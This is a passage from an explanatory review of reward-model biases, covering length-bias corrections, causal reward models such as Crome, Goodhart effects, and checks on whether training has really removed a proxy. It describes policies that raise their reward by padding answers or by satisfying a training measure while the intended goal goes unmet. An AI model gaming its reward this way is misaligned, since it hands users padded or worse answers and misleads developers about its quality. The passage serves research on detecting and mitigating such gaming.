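Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published method that estimates how scores vary with length and corrects for it. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the *same* prompt, four of the models now tended to give higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of these the bias was stronger than the original bias for or against length. A policy chooses among answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure overstated the correction's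 success.

A survey of 30 published works on removing biases found that none reported enough evidence to establish a successful mitigation. Twelve showed improvement in the policy's own answers but did not report changes in a stated set of other spurious features. This lack of evidence doesn't mean the methods failed.

The researchers recommend using the corrected reward model either to choose the best of several answers or to train a policy briefly, with at least two starting policies. Developers should then report changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They should also report the overall scale of the scores before and after correction, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving the penalty for departing from the starting policy.

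### Reward models trained to respond to causes

A reward model can give length a positive weight even when no one prefers longer answers. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of an answer's content and its length. Human preferences depend only on the content, which the reward model measures imperfectly. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53 because length helps predict the part of quality that the content measure misses. A policy can then raise its reward by padding its answers. A causal estimate that adjusts for length gives the correct weight of about 0, but the researchers already knew which variable to adjust for.

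*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies a similar idea inside the reward model. It separates factors that determine quality from factors such as length and style, and tries to keep the second group out of the score. Padding a math solution without changing its quality should then leave its reward unchanged.

Developers may not know which spurious features to remove. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) trains a reward model, Crome, without requiring that knowledge. A language model lists causes of quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects, and Crome learns to prefer the better version. Crome also trains on pairs of answers placed with an unrelated question and labeled as ties. Since neither answers the question, differences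 in length or style should not earn either one a higher score.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also did better at choosing the best of several answers, and this advantage held as the number of answers grew. This second result is more relevant here, because choosing from more answers optimizes the score more strongly and gives rare flaws in it more chances to affect the choice.

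Lamparth and colleagues show that audit-only tests such as RewardBench are insufficient. They cite a study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers does test the score under selection, but even if the chosen answers are better on average, they could still be shifting towards another spurious feature.

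Crome also depends on a language model to identify the causes of quality and to change one of them without changing much else. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites are imperfect. If the more accurate versions are usually longer, they can become another source of length bias in the reward model. The tie examples are meant to counteract this, but they train the reward model to ignore length when comparing irrelevant answers, and this may not fully carry over to relevant ones.

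Length may not be purely spurious, since a longer answer may be better because it is more complete. A reward model that ignored length altogether could lose useful information. Lamparth and colleagues argue that human comparisons alone cannot show which features cause quality, so any causal method needs further assumptions or interventions.

In *On the strength of goodhart's law* (2025), Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that ignoring causal structure leads to a mismatch between the goal and the measure that a system optimizes. They distinguish three structures: an ordinary confounding factor, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascade. Their conclusion is a reason to take causes into account, but it doesn't show that a system that has learned the right structure is safe from Goodhart effects. In the example with length, confidence and accuracy, the developers knew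 which feature was spurious, and removing it could still make the policy worse.

### Checks for each use

For diagnosis, the investigator needs cases where the intended goal and the proxy disagree, and these cases must not have been used to find or label the features. The investigator also needs to measure again after any further training. A developer can also turn diagnosis into selection unintentionally. If a developer measures the proxy's weight in 20 versions of a policy and releases the one with the lowest weight, that version may just be the one in which the measurement works worst.

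After a single edit, the developer should measure the proxy's causal weight again, along with the weights of other likely proxies and the policy's performance on the intended goal. These measurements have to come after any retraining. For a reward model, they also have to cover the answers of a policy optimized for the edited score.

Repeated optimization needs all of this, and the developer should also update the features or probes as the network changes during training. Some others should be held out, so that they never affect the loss or the choice of policy. If the training measure improves but the held-out ones do not, the policy has probably learned to satisfy the training measure. A developer who changes the training and tries again whenever the held-out features give a bad result is optimizing against them too, and will need new ones.

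Held-out features can also fail along with the training measure, because they come from the same network and may have the same blind spots. The developer therefore still needs new cases where the intended goal and the proxy disagree, with outcomes that someone can judge without using the features.
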